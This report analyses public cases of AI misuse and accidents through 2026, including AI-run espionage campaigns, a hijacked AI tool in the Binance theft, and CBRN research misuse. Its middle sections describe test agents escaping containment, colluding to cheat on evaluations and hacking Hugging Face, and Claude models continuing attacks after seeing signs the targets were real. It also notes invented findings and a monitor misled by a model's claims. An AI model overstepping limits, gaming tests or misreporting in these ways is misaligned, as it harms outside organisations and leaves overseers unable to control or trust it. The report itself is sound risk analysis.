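Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of deliberate misuse. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Some coverage confused targets with break-ins, such as CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which describes at least 30 breaches.

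Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. If both estimates are right, one or two people could have run it with AI.

But the percentage seems to leave out the software framework that controlled Claude. People built it in advance, and Klein called building it the hardest part. A share of the work is also a poor measure of who was in charge. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and made the most important decision, which was to approve the attack.

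Outside experts raised several other doubts:

- The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no technical indicators that defenders could use, and that the attackers' methods were already widely available. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately.
- Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said it was unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well.
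- Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, saw "a hybrid model" in which people directed the AI, as Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports.
- Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen.

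Most of these doubts are about how independently Claude worked, and they do not challenge the basic account of the campaign. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including logins that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The case is good evidence that AI can do most of the routine work in a real espionage campaign, but much weaker evidence that AI helped the attackers break into more targets, because nobody knows how many of the 30 they would have broken into without it.

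### Campaigns in 2026

A year later, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic linked to a known espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator stole designs from drone manufacturers and, in a separate attack in North Africa, more than 300,000 national identity records. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, reworked it.

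In July, Microsoft had described part of this campaign, which targeted hotel guests. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not necessarily its claims about AI's role.

Criminals used AI in similar ways. People whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another break-in, they reached the data of about 200 organisations through one software supplier, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

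Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helped an attacker by looking at the attack's speed, scale and depth. These judgements are useful, but unlike a trial, they have no control group. A criminal who breaks into a company within hours may be fast because of AI, experience or the company's poor security.

The public record also lags behind the technology. None of Anthropic's cyber cases involved its strongest Fable or Mythos models, and all of them predate GPT-6 Astra, which did very well in laboratory tests. The cases might therefore understate what attackers could do now, although the strongest models have stronger safeguards.

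In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a working exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The exploit targeted a previously unknown software flaw, and the attacker planned to use it widely. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery may have prevented this. Google inferred both the AI's role and the prevention of the attack, so this is weaker evidence than a break-in with known victims.

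### The PHP flaws

AI can also find flaws before attackers do. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026).

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, as SC Media UK explains in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

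Defenders seem to have done well in those first five days, but the decoys show that the danger was real, and an attacker who got in quietly might go unnoticed for much longer. It is also unclear whether AI made the world safer overall in this case. Without AI, the flaws might have stayed hidden for years, or a criminal might have found them first.

How much defenders gain from finding a flaw first depends heavily on how quickly people install the fix. If a million websites had a flaw and 95% installed the fix within a week, 50,000 would still be open to attack. AI can speed up the search for flaws, but a small hospital with one overworked technician may be no quicker to update its website.

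### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November report in Futurism on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The AI tool involved in this $6.3 billion loss belonged to Binance, so it could be misleading to describe the loss as caused by AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, AI mattered mainly because it gave the attackers another way in.

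Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI tool. If the hackers had a 60% chance of success without it and an 80% chance with it, the tool would have added 20 percentage points, or about $1.3 billion in expected losses. Its contribution could range from nothing, if the hackers would certainly have found another way in, to the whole loss, if the tool was their only possible route.

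### Models that entered real systems

The accidents of 2026 involved no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when its agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

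OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them.

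In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how significant this was. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role on 21 July and later added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

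The outside investigation was valuable but limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say every important removal is noted in it. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own network, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

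The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three of the company's four incidents. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation, but a set-up error had left it with internet access.

| Claude model | Effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
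|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems | Had tried to abandon the task but could not |
| Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation and continued |
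| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (making a model behave as intended). It was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped without being told to.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same transcript. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took harmful actions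 about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

The change of view is a good reason to distrust early explanations of such incidents, including a model's own. Anthropic had relied too much on what Mythos 5 wrote about being in a simulation, and one of the company's automated monitors made the same mistake when Anthropic tested it on the transcript.

Other organisations have reported similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI Security Institute disclosed one on 4 August in which Mythos 5 had deliberately been given internet access. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

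### Security threat or loss of control?

People who study these accidents disagree about what kind of problem they are. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions no human directed, and one of the outside investigators takes a similar view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that it was mainly a failure of containment and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome.

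Both views are partly right. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, in which a set-up error left the models with internet access. It is a less complete solution to the OpenAI case, because those agents found and exploited unknown flaws in the barrier. Companies can strengthen their barriers, but they also need models that don't attack outsiders when a barrier fails.

The accidents fit better under "Control" than "Security" in Uuk and colleagues' scheme, because no government was involved and nobody wanted the attacks to happen. The companies lost control only partly and temporarily, since they could still shut the models down once they knew what was happening. But the harm was the same as in an ordinary cyberattack, and Hugging Face's engineers had to respond before they knew who or what was behind it.

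The accidents therefore show that a single ability, hacking, can contribute to two categories of risk. They also involved all three of the EU Code's groups of risk sources at once: the models could hack, they tended to act recklessly, and their environment let them reach the internet. A government that counted only deliberate attacks as security threats would miss these cases. California's law has the opposite gap. It focuses on attacks without meaningful human oversight, which fits a runaway model better than the 2025 espionage campaign. None of these accidents came close to causing society-wide harm, so they are evidence about the sources of systemic risk rather than examples of it.

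### Public cases involving CBRN weapons

The public record contains much less about CBRN weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of biological research and believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform. The lack of earlier cases could therefore be due as much to a lack of reporting as to a lack of misuse.

Two of the five cases involved plans to give dangerous viruses new or stronger properties, one of them at a military research institute. In a third, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two involved toxins that could also have medical uses.

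The amount of help Claude gave varied widely. In the military case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests it first detected, although Claude later helped edit the project's research papers. In the second virus case, the safeguards limited the researcher to older, weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. They did little to impede the toxin research, because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons. Bans also had a limited effect. The operator of one service that resold access to Claude was back within days.

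Intent is the hardest thing to establish. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm, and the same work could contribute to vaccines or medicines. When the company checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

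The best-known criminal investigations in which someone consulted a chatbot involve conventional explosives, not CBRN weapons. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a soldier had used ChatGPT while planning to blow up a vehicle outside a hotel. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only information already public on the internet. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with supplying materials to the bomber of a California fertility clinic. Their complaint said the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Both bombers died, so no trial will establish how much the chatbots helped them.

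Intelligence agencies may know of cases that the public does not. On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. He said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes. MI5 also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026. McCallum's statement is useful because he can see secret evidence, but outsiders cannot check what the statement covers or whether MI5 has stopped any early-stage plots.

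### What the quiet years show

No known mass-casualty CBRN attack depended on AI in the four years from the release of ChatGPT to the end of November 2026. If the chance of such an attack is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of four years without one is (1 − *p*)^4.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of four quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98.8% |
| 1.5% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 65.6% |
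| 25% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 6.3% |

Even if the yearly chance of such an event were an alarming 10%, four years without one would be the most likely result. At the usual 5% significance level, the four-year record rules out only yearly chances above about 53%. Ten years without an event would lower that limit to about 26%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 years.

The record should therefore change few people's minds. Someone who began by thinking that 0.3% and 1.5% were equally likely would now give the lower figure a probability of about 51%. Someone who began by thinking that 1% and 10% were equally likely would change their view more, and would now give the higher figure about 41%. The record is also compatible with considerable expert concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national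 security experts, in which 70% thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years.

The calculation assumes that the danger stays the same, which is unlikely while models keep improving. If the chance of an attack were 0.5% in the first year and doubled every year, there would still be a 93% chance of four years without an attack, but the chance of one in the fifth year would be 8%. The absence of attacks with the weak models of 2023 is therefore very little evidence about the risk in 2027. Governments might also fail to recognise AI's role in an attack, or take years to establish it.

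Frequent events are much more informative than rare ones. If Britain's infrastructure incidents were independent, chance alone would usually move a yearly total of about 200 by no more than about 28 in either direction. A rise to 250 would stand out within a year, although investigators would still have to work out whether AI had caused it. For biological weapons, the closest equivalent is a count of suspicious research and failed attempts, which are probably far more common than successful attacks. If developers repeated Anthropic's 30-day check every few months with the same methods, they might notice a worrying trend before anyone was hurt.
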